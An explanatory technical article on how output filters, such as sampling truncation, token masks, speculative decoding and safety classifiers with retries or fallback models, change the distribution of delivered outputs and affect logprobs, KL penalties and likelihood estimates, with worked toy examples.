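# How output filtering affects likelihoods, KL penalties and safety tools based on log-probabilities

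## Token probabilities, output filters and what is delivered

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To write an answer, a serving system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The token probabilities also determine the probability of every complete output, which many methods for training language models and checking their safety rely on.

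Users seldom receive samples directly from a language model. The software around the model discards unlikely tokens, blocks some answers, replaces others and sometimes picks the best of several. An output filter is any rule that changes which outputs the user gets after the model has computed its probabilities. The filter leaves those probabilities unchanged, so they can differ from the probabilities with which users receive each output.

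### From logits to the probability of an output

At each position the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here z stands for the logits and π for the policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. If the prompt is "The sky is" and the four tokens in a toy vocabulary, "blue", "clear", "grey" and "falling", have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

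The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens. If the model draws "blue" with probability 0.64 and then the end marker with probability 0.5, the output has probability 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. These products soon become too small for a computer to store, so practitioners use the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or logprob. The logprob of an output is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, which in this example is −0.45 + (−0.69) = −1.14.

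Perplexity lets us compare outputs of different lengths. It is the exponential of the average negative logprob per token. Here it is exp(1.13 / 2) = 1.76, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1.76 tokens. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Exponentials are never zero, so softmax leaves all four toy tokens in the support. A rule that forbids "falling" reduces the support to three tokens.

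KL divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The log ratio ln(P/Q) is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for heads and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for tails. The fair coin lands on each half the time, so KL(P‖Q) is their average, 0.51. Reversing the ratio and averaging over tosses of the biased coin gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.37, so the order matters. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q cannot, as it would be here if Q never landed tails.

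### The reference policy and the uses of logprobs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that a learned reward model scores highly. Too much of this training produces repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. To limit this, training usually penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, which is a fixed earlier version of the model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so the trainer samples some from the current policy, computes their logprobs under both models and averages the difference. This estimate is valid if the samples follow the current policy's distribution.

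Logprobs are popular well beyond this penalty because one pass over a text yields the logprob of every token, even if a person wrote the text. A trainer can adjust the model's parameters to raise or lower logprobs directly, and a monitor can flag text whose perplexity looks unusual. Auditors value logprobs for studying rare behaviour, since they can score an output in a single pass even if it would appear only about once in a million samples. All three uses rely on a number computed from the model to describe the outputs that people receive, but it may not describe them accurately when an output filter is applied.

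### One request through a serving system

The sampler in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, changes the logits in a fixed order before it draws a token. It first applies any token masks, which forbid tokens outside an allowed list or tokens that would complete a banned word. A mask sets a forbidden token's logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The sampler then adds any fixed biases to chosen logits and penalises tokens that have already appeared.

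The sampler then divides every logit by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the toy logits, which raises the probability of "blue" from 0.64 to 0.86 and lowers that of "falling" from 0.03 to 0.002. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Truncated sampling then draws only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the form these methods share. The sampler divides each surviving token's probability by the kept mass, which is the survivors' total probability, and gives every other token a probability of zero. In the toy example, with k = 2 and a temperature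 of 1, the kept mass is 0.88, and the probabilities of "blue" and "clear" become 0.73 and 0.27.

The order of the steps affects the result. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps three of the toy tokens at a temperature of 1, but only two at 0.5, because the lower temperature has already piled more probability onto "blue". Whatever the settings, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that the outcome is ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. (Serving software may report logprobs from before or after the adjustment, which matters for policy gradients.)

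Filters that run on generated text can classify it by meaning. If a classifier rejects an output, the system may resample from the same model until one passes. The user then receives a sample from the filtered policy, which is the original policy restricted to accepted outputs and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The system can also replace a rejected output with a refusal or another model's answer. It can generate several outputs and deliver the one with the highest score (best-of-n), or edit the text before sending it.

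| Filter | Acts on | What happens to the model's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Each token | Sharpens or flattens; above zero, the support stays the same |
| Top-k, top-p, min-p | Each token | Improbable tokens drop to zero |
| Token mask | Each token | Forbidden tokens drop to zero, however probable they were |
| Reject and retry | Whole output | Only the accepted set remains |
| Refusal or fallback | Whole or partial output | Rejected probability moves to a fixed message or another model's answers |
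| Best-of-n | Several outputs | Probability shifts towards high scores; a poor output still arrives if every draw is poor |
| Editing | Finished text | Probability moves to texts that the model may almost never write |

### A deployed classifier

Guard models now check both prompts and responses in most production deployments, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier. A guard that waits for the finished response may act after the user has read it, and holding the response back until it is checked means the user can't read it as the model writes it. HaloGuard scores the response as it streams and can halt it partway. The guard can then make two new kinds of error, stopping a text that would have stayed harmless or stopping a harmful one too late. Halting the stream also delivers a fragment to which the model may have given almost no probability as a complete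 output.

Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers on several Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, that can decline a request before any output or partway through it. The developer then gets a normal response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that repeating the request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. Developers can instead have the request retried on a different Claude model.

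If the classifier blocks the response before any output, the second model writes the whole answer. If it blocks a streamed response midway, the second model continues from the partial text, so the user reads one answer written by two models. If the response isn't streamed, the system drops any partial text and the second model starts again. For about an hour afterwards, further turns of the conversation can go straight to the second model. Two users who send the same words to the same named model may therefore be sampling from different distributions.

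What is delivered also depends on the channel. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to a less capable model is on by default and comes with a notice and a label, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Developers have to turn it on. According to the documentation, developers who want to see how the model reasoned can request a summary of its reasoning, which is a mild case of editing. By contrast, refusals that the model writes itself are ordinary samples from the policy, and its logprobs cover them like any other text.

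*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built classifiers of this type to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. The probe alone does not change what users receive. In a shadow deployment on production traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

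Such a rate is often negligible for statistics over all traffic, but logprobs and KL divergences are conditional on a prompt. A classifier aimed at a few subjects may block nearly every answer to some prompts while leaving answers to most prompts unaffected. Safety researchers tend to study prompts on exactly those subjects.

### Three distributions for one request

It helps to distinguish three distributions. The model's distribution is the policy π, computed from unmodified logits. The sampler's distribution is the one tokens are drawn from, after masks, biases, penalties, temperature and truncation. The delivered distribution is over the outputs the user receives, after every retry, fallback, ranking and edit.

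A word can have different probabilities in the model, after sampling and after output filtering. For example, a model might give "blue" a probability of 0.64, which a top-2 sampler raises to 0.73, leaving 0.27 for "clear". If a classifier then blocks "clear" and hands the request to a second model, which answers "blue" half the time, the delivered probability of "blue" is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.87. Each figure is correct, but a method that needs one of them will give wrong results if it uses another.

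Outsiders often cannot see or set the earlier stages. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers on OpenAI's forum reported that the company's API rejected requests for logprobs from most GPT-5-series models, though GPT-5.1 returned some. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* notes that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores developers' temperature, top-p and top-k settings, so the provider controls sampling. Evaluators can still track the last stage. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records which model served each response when a classifier triggers a fallback, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

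### Speculative decoding, a rejection step that changes nothing

Rejecting tokens does not have to alter the output distribution. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models, often rejects tokens and still reproduces the target model's distribution exactly. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model scores them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. Leviathan et al. measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model.

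At each position, the target model has a distribution p over the next token, and the draft model has a distribution q. The system accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from max(0, p − q), rescaled to sum to one. For example, suppose p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "blue", "clear" and "grey", and q is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability that each token is proposed and accepted is min(p, q), or 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The system rejects the proposal with the remaining probability of 0.2 and always replaces it with "blue", the only token for which p exceeds q. This raises the total for "blue" to 0.6, so the output distribution is exactly p.

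The same sum works for any pair of distributions, because min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) always equals p. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) proved the result independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. The replacement draw makes the output follow p. If the system instead answered each rejection with a fresh proposal from the draft model under the same acceptance rule, the output probabilities would be 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. A safety classifier that rejects and retries has no such correction, and it should not have one, since its purpose is to change the output.

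The distribution p in this argument already includes temperature and truncation, so speculative decoding preserves the sampler's distribution, including any difference from the model's own. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, tested this guarantee by generating about 9,200 tokens with speculative decoding and about 9,200 without it, and found no detectable difference in token frequencies (p = 0.976). The test pools tokens from all positions, so it is weaker evidence than the proof. Chordiya also found that, on one laptop setup, processing tokens in a batch of five instead of one at a time shifted logits by up to 0.1, even without speculative decoding. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as lossless up to hardware precision and does not guarantee stable logprobs between runs.

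Looser acceptance rules give up the guarantee for more speed. Leviathan and his co-authors consider a lenient version that multiplies q by a factor l below 1 before the comparison, which lets a token's probability rise to at most p/l. With l = 0.5, the system accepts every proposal in the example, so the output follows the draft model's distribution and "grey" appears at twice its target probability. Other systems accept any draft token that truncated sampling from the target would have allowed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows that these systems sample from the draft model, restricted to the allowed set. If that set is "blue" and "clear", they produce each half the time, whereas a truncated target would give 0.67 and 0.33. One such system was less accurate than the properly truncated target by 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,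 and by 6.67 points on the much harder AIME competition problems.

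## The likelihood of an output that passed a filter

Some systems check each answer with a yes-or-no filter and resample from the same model until one passes. Users then receive each accepted answer more often than its probability under the model, because the accepted answers take over the probability of the rejected ones. The size of the increase depends on the acceptance probability, the chance that one sample passes. The model's logits don't include this number, so anyone who wants the likelihood of a delivered answer has to bound or estimate the acceptance probability.

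### The filtered policy

Let A be the accepted set for a given prompt. The acceptance probability is the total probability of its members:

Z = Σ π(x), summed over every x in A

An accepted output x can reach the user on the first draw, with probability π(x). If the filter rejects the first draw, which happens with probability 1 − Z, x can arrive on the second draw instead, and so on. These chances form a geometric series:

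π(x) + (1 − Z) π(x) + (1 − Z)² π(x) + … = π(x) / Z

Under the resulting filtered policy, each accepted output has its original probability divided by Z, and each rejected output has probability zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink, and the model has only four possible answers: "tea" with probability 0.5, "beer" with 0.3, "juice" with 0.15 and "gin" with 0.05. A filter that rejects alcohol accepts "tea" and "juice", so the probability of passing, Z, is 0.65. Under the filtered policy, "tea" has probability 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 and "juice" has 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. The logprob of "tea" rises from −0.69 to −0.26 and that of "juice" from −1.90 to −1.47. Both rise by 0.43, which is −log Z (using natural logarithms).

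The shift is the same for every accepted answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. "Tea" is 3.3 times as likely as "juice" with or without the filter. Comparisons between prompts are less reliable because Z depends on the prompt. If accepted answers to two prompts have the same logprob under the model, but the filter accepts every sample for the first prompt and one in a hundred for the second, users who send the second prompt receive its answer 100 times as often as the logprob implies.

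### Why the model does not reveal Z

The corresponding sum for a single token is easy, because the model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, and a program can add up the permitted ones. Z is a sum over every complete output that the filter accepts, and there are far too many outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. One pass through the model gives the probability of any one of them, but the filter would also have to check each one, and the calculation would have to be repeated for each new prompt.

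The outputs seen so far put some bounds on Z. If the filter has accepted "tea" and rejected "beer", Z must be between 0.5 and 0.7. These bounds help little when outputs are long, because each output has such a small probability that even after millions of them, Z could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Another idea is to train a second model to include the filter's effect in its token probabilities, so that its logprobs are the filtered ones and Z is not needed. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) proved that this is impossible in general if the model must compute its next-token probabilities efficiently. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. It uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that accepts only correct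 solutions. A second model that matched the filtered policy would never write an unsolvable puzzle, so its token probabilities would quickly reveal whether any given puzzle had a solution. This is a worst-case result, so it still allows exact solutions for some simple filters. It also allows good approximations, which Kim and colleagues trained.

### How far the filter moves the distribution

The KL divergence from the filtered policy to the original follows at once. Every sample from the filtered policy has the same log-ratio, −log Z, so the average is −log Z as well:

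KL(filtered ‖ original) = −log Z

In the drinks example this is 0.43 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the original model can answer "beer" and the filtered policy cannot. Even one banned output with a probability of one in a billion would make it infinite. A method that uses the reverse divergence therefore can't usefully measure how much a strict filter changed the policy.

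Of all the distributions that obey the filter, the filtered policy is the closest to the original model, as Kim and colleagues explain. To see why, let Q be any distribution over accepted outputs. On those outputs, π(x) is Z times the filtered probability, so

KL(Q ‖ original) = KL(Q ‖ filtered) − log Z

The first term on the right is zero if Q is the filtered policy and positive otherwise. For example, a system that always answered "tea" would also pass the filter, but its divergence from the model would be 0.69, of which 0.26 comes from dropping "juice" and 0.43 from the filter itself. Token masks, which block words during generation, also enforce a rule but generally produce a different distribution from the filtered policy.

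Rejecting and retrying draws exact samples from the filtered policy, but it can be slow. The average number of draws is 1/Z, or 1.54 in the example. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence. They derive this for filters on single tokens, and the algebra is the same for whole outputs. At an acceptance probability of one in a hundred, the divergence is 4.6 nats and the average is 100 draws. At one in a million, the divergence only triples, to 13.8 nats, but the average rises to a million draws.

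### Capped retries and fallbacks

A prompt can take more draws than these averages. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that retrying offers no guarantee on how many samples the system must reject before one passes. If Z is zero for some prompt, the filtered policy does not exist and the system would retry forever. A practical system stops after K draws and sends a fallback, such as a fixed refusal message.

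The user receives the fallback only if all K draws fail. The accepted outputs share the remaining probability in their usual proportions:

P(fallback) = (1 − Z)^K

P(accepted output x) = [π(x) / Z] × [1 − (1 − Z)^K]

The table applies this to the drinks example.

| Output | Model | K = 1 | K = 4 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| "juice" | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
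| "beer" or "gin" | 0.350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback message | almost 0 | 0.350 | 0.015 | 0 |

With K = 1, the system never retries, so accepted outputs keep the probabilities the model gave them. The filter only moves the probability of rejected outputs to the fallback. The model's logprob therefore gives the likelihood of an accepted output without correction. Anthropic's classifiers work this way when they decline a request before any output and there is no fallback model.

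For larger K, the delivered probability of an accepted answer is the model's probability multiplied by [1 − (1 − Z)^K] / Z, which is the average number of draws per request. The system always makes a first draw, makes a second with probability 1 − Z, a third with probability (1 − Z)², and so on up to K, and these probabilities add up to that expression. In the example with K = 4, the average is 1.515 draws, and 0.5 × 1.515 gives the 0.758 in the table. An operator who logs the number of draws for repeated requests with one prompt can therefore estimate the delivered probability without working out Z.

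A cap on attempts matters most when the filter rejects nearly everything. If Z is 0.01 and K is 4, the user gets the fallback 96% of the time. The user gets each output that passes the filter 3.9 times as often as its probability under the model, whereas the formula π(x)/Z gives 100 times.

Even a rare fallback can have a large effect on KL divergence. Suppose the model writes the exact refusal message with probability e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. With K = 4, the drinks system sends that message only 1.5% of the time, but each one has a log-ratio of about 36. The divergence of the delivered distribution from the model rises to 0.95 nats, more than double the 0.43 nats with unlimited retries. Over half of the 0.95 comes from the refusal message, which is unrelated to how the model answers the prompt. Excluding fallback messages before computing the average removes this part.

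If the fallback is a second model, the delivered distribution is a mixture of the filtered policy and the second model's distribution, which has weight (1 − Z)^K. The second model could also answer "beer", unless it has its own filter. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes a setting that tries several fallback models in order, and each adds another term to the mixture.

Published intervention rates are averages over many prompts, so we cannot determine Z for a single prompt from them. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, safeguards passed queries to Claude Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is per session, and a session can contain many requests.

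### Small loss gaps and large changes

So far the outputs have come from the filtered system itself, but researchers may instead want to know how likely a filtered model is to produce texts that people wrote. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind filtered a model's output to remove toxic text and wanted to know whether this made the model worse at covering particular groups of people. They compared the model's loss on sentences from Wikipedia with and without the filter, and called the difference the loss gap. The loss is the average negative logprob per token, or the logarithm of perplexity.

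A strict filter would give an infinite loss on any sentence it rejects. The analysis therefore uses a softer rule, which always accepts text with a toxicity score below a threshold and accepts other text with a small probability ε. (The inequality in the printed algorithm is reversed, which would keep the toxic text.) If the filter accepts x with probability c(x), which is either 1 or ε, the filtered probability of x is π(x)c(x)/Z, where Z is the average of c(x) over samples from the model.

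The appendix gives three ways to compute this likelihood. One is to estimate Z from samples and plug it into the formula. Another avoids Z altogether. Since Z is at most 1, dividing by it can only raise the result, so π(x)c(x) is a lower bound on the likelihood. The last replaces c(x) by its smallest possible value, which gives a cruder lower bound of επ(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, turns the cruder bound into a limit on the loss gap:

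added loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

With ε = 10⁻⁸, a filter almost never lets rejected text through, yet −ln(ε) is only 18.4. The filter lowers a document's likelihood once, whatever its length, so the per-token loss on a rejected document rises by at most 0.18 if it has 100 tokens and 0.018 if it has 1,000. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning a female actor. Such texts would almost disappear from the output, but the per-token loss on them would hardly change.

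They also measured loss gaps for real toxicity classifiers, using the bound π(x)c(x), so every figure in this table is an upper limit on the true gap. The first row is for a filter that draws four outputs and returns the least toxic (best-of-n with n = 4). The other rows use the threshold shown, with ε = 10⁻⁸.

| Filter | Male actors | Female actors | Asian-American | African-American | European-American | Hispanic-American |
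|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Most of these gaps are small next to the unfiltered model's loss, which was around 3.4 to 3.7 on such sentences, but even a small gap can mean that the filter rejected many sentences. Under this bound, accepted sentences add nothing to the gap and each rejected one adds 18.4 divided by its length, so we can calculate the share rejected from the gap. If the sentences were 25 tokens long, a gap of 0.05 would mean that the filter rejected about 7% of them, and a gap of 0.30 would mean about 41%.

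The filter in their main experiments combined both rules. It drew up to four outputs, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and returned the least toxic of the four if none passed. They argue that its loss gap must be smaller than the best-of-4 gap, which was at most 0.13. On harmless prompts, the filter cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 0.44 to 0.05. The toxicity and loss figures come from different sets of text, so they can't be compared directly, but they fit the bound's prediction that a filter can change the output greatly while barely changing the loss.

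By contrast, a model trained only on the least toxic 22% of the documents had a loss 0.9 higher per token on the most toxic texts, because it was worse at predicting tokens throughout those texts. Yet it produced toxic continuations of the same harmless prompts more often than the output-filtered model did, with a probability of 0.17. The method with the larger loss gap was therefore less effective at reducing toxic output.

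Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large loss gap can demonstrate bias, but a small one does not rule it out. They use a thought experiment to extend this warning to filtered training data. In it, a model matches its training data perfectly, and a new model is trained to copy its filtered outputs. This is equivalent to training on filtered data, so a perfect copy would have the same small loss gap and the same bias. They acknowledge that real training is imperfect and can add or amplify biases.

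The measurements come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the toxicity classifiers of 2021, and no published work seems to have repeated them with a recent model and filter. The bound is algebraic, so it applies to any model. Later work supports the wider point that likelihoods can miss important changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing a model could raise some token logprobs and lower others by roughly equal amounts, leaving perplexity unchanged while the generated text got worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts one long sequence accurately and confidently must get another wrong despite very low perplexity on it. *SOL* (2026) similarly criticizes generative perplexity, which scores a model's samples under a fixed second model, because it averages over single sequences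 and doesn't account for how the samples are distributed.

None of these three papers tests an output filter. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* recommends reporting KL divergence as well as perplexity. This helps with filters only if the divergence is computed over whole outputs. A filter that accepts one output in a hundred produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the unfiltered model. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token, which looks as harmless as the loss gaps above.

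### Estimating Z from samples

Someone with access to both the model and the filter can estimate Z for a prompt by drawing M samples and calculating the fraction that pass. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals Z. With 1,000 samples in the drinks example, the typical error would be about 0.015.

Computing KL divergences and logprobs requires an estimate of −log Z, and that estimate is infinite if no sample passes the filter. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) compares the problem to playing a slot machine and losing the first 100 bets. The player can infer that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but cannot tell whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to keep playing, but it is 2.3 nats on a logarithmic scale.

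Adding one to both the number of passes and the number of samples keeps the estimate finite but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose Z is 0.001 and M is 100. About 90% of the time no sample passes, and the estimate of −log Z is then ln(101) = 4.6, while the true value is 6.9. No formula based on a fixed number of samples can remove the bias completely, because the average value of any such estimate is a polynomial in Z of degree at most M, and the logarithm is not a polynomial.

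### Inverse binomial sampling

van Opheusden and colleagues solve this by letting the number of samples vary. Their method, inverse binomial sampling, keeps drawing until the first success. If that comes on draw T, the estimate is

estimate of −log Z = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

and zero if T = 1. The proof, adapted from a 1959 theorem by de Groot, takes a few lines. The term 1/k is part of the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^k. The average of the estimate is therefore

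(1 − Z) + (1 − Z)²/2 + (1 − Z)³/3 + …

This is the Taylor series for −log Z around Z = 1, which converges for 0 < Z ≤ 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any filter with a nonzero chance of accepting an output.

The method was designed for models of human behaviour whose likelihoods are too hard to calculate. A researcher reruns the model until it produces the participant's response, then converts the number of runs into an estimated log-likelihood. Retrying until an output passes a filter is the same procedure, except that the output has to pass the filter instead of matching the participant's response. The 2020 paper does not cover language model filters, but its proof applies to them unchanged. A system that already retries only needs to record the number of draws.

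In the drinks example, the first draw passes 65% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. The first pass comes on the second draw 23% of the time, giving 1, and on the third draw 8% of the time, giving 1.5. Averaged over all runs, including the rarer, longer ones, the estimate is 0.43, which is the correct value. Single estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.62 here, but the variance never exceeds π²/6 (where π is the number 3.14), however small Z is, so the standard deviation is at most 1.28. Averaging 1,000 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04 or less.

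If the estimates come from 1,000 different prompts, their average is an unbiased estimate of the average of −log Z across prompts, which is the average KL divergence caused by the filter. Taking −log of the overall acceptance rate instead understates this divergence whenever Z differs between prompts, as it typically does for classifiers aimed at a few subjects. Suppose the filter accepts every output for half of the prompts and one in a hundred for the other half. The overall acceptance rate is 50.5%, and −ln(0.505) is 0.68 nats, but the average KL divergence is 2.3 nats, the average of 0 and 4.6.

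Retry counts can also be used to estimate an individual answer's logprob under the filtered policy. An answer that passes follows the filtered policy however many draws it took, so which answer is delivered is independent of the retry count. Adding the estimate of −log Z to the model's logprob for that answer therefore gives an unbiased estimate. For one answer, the noise can easily be larger than the correction, so the estimate is best used in averages.

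Some calculations need Z or 1/Z. The number of draws T is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, as Lipkin and colleagues note, but 1/T is a biased estimate of Z. In the drinks example, 1/T averages 0.80, although Z is 0.65. Lipkin and colleagues remove the bias by continuing until a second output passes. If the second pass comes on draw S, then 1/(S − 1) is an unbiased estimate of Z. S takes the value s with probability (s − 1) Z² (1 − Z)^(s−2), so the factor s − 1 cancels when we average 1/(S − 1), and summing the rest over s gives Z²/Z = Z. Waiting for the second pass doubles the average number of draws, to 2/Z.

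All these estimates assume that the draws are independent and that Z stays the same across draws. A system that rewrites the prompt after a rejection, raises the temperature or switches model breaks this assumption. So does adaptive rejection sampling, which never repeats an output the filter has rejected. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also uses each failure to rule out other invalid outputs that begin the same way. This saves draws and keeps the distribution of accepted outputs correct, but a short run of failures no longer shows that Z is large. For the simpler adaptive method, applied one token at a time, Lipkin et al. derive a corrected estimate that also uses the probabilities of the rejected tokens.

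### The bias from a retry cap

When a capped system stops after K failures, the operator knows only that T is greater than K. The natural choice is to count all K failures, which gives an estimate of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K for that request. Averaged over requests, these estimates give only the first K terms of the series for −log Z. The missing terms are all positive, so the estimate is too low.

Leaving out requests that ended in a fallback makes the bias worse, because those requests provide most of the evidence that Z is small. The table shows the average result of each choice with K = 4.

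| Z | Requests ending in a fallback | True −log Z | Average if all failures count | Average if fallbacks are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.5% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 2.30 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4.61 | 2.04 | 1.08 |

In the drinks example, the cap hardly matters if the operator counts all failures, because the true value is only 0.0015 higher. If a filter rejects nearly everything, no amount of data will correct the estimate. With four draws, the estimate can never exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, but the true value for an acceptance probability of one in a million is 13.8.

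*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks with right or wrong answers, uses the same shortened series with the chance of a correct answer in place of Z. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the success rate. Each further term gives more weight to tasks the model rarely solves, and the full series maximises the logarithm of the success rate. A small number of attempts limits training in the same way that a retry cap limits the estimate, and the loss is greatest where success is rare.

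van Opheusden and colleagues also had to stop their method from running forever, and they suggest two precautions. One is to build in a small chance of a completely random response, so that every observation has some chance of a match. The probability ε in the toxicity filter serves a similar purpose, though it changes the distribution being measured. Their other suggestion is to stop once the estimated log-likelihood of the whole dataset falls below a chosen floor. This adds a bias that becomes exponentially small as the dataset grows, provided that the true value is well above the floor.

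For a deployed filter, a simpler remedy is to keep drawing in the background for a random sample of requests after the user receives the fallback. The extra outputs never leave the system, and the completed counts give an unbiased estimate. This works for moderately strict filters but needs a lot of compute for very strict ones, since the average number of draws is still 1/Z. If the operator has only capped logs, the average that counts all failures is still a lower bound on −log Z, apart from sampling error.

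## Blocking tokens compared with rejecting whole outputs

Rejecting finished outputs until one passes can take a very large number of draws. Many systems avoid this by masking, which means forbidding, at each step, every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. The first output they finish then complies. Masking and rejection allow the same outputs but produce them with different probabilities.

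### A two-token example

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Its second token is either permitted or forbidden, and the permitted one has probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

A system that rejects and retries draws from the filtered policy. The permitted outputs have probabilities 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which sum to Z = 0.42. The system returns the output that starts with A with probability 0.06/0.42, or about 14%.

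A masked sampler blocks nothing at the first step, because both A and B can lead to a permitted output. At the second step, it blocks the forbidden token, which leaves only the permitted one. The sampler therefore produces the output that starts with A 60% of the time.

| Output | Model | Masking | Rejecting and retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then permitted | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| B, then permitted | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
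| A, then forbidden | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then forbidden | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Under the model, the permitted B output is six times as likely as the permitted A output. Rejection preserves that ratio, whereas masking makes the A output 1.5 times as likely as the B output. The KL divergences from the original model also differ:

KL(masked ‖ original) = 0.6 ln(0.60/0.06) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.36) = 1.42 nats

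KL(filtered ‖ original) = −ln 0.42 = 0.87 nats

Any distribution that obeys the rule has a divergence from the model of at least 0.868. This divergence equals −log Z, which is 0.868 here, plus the distribution's divergence from the filtered policy, which cannot be negative. For the masked distribution, the sum is 0.868 + 0.556 = 1.424.

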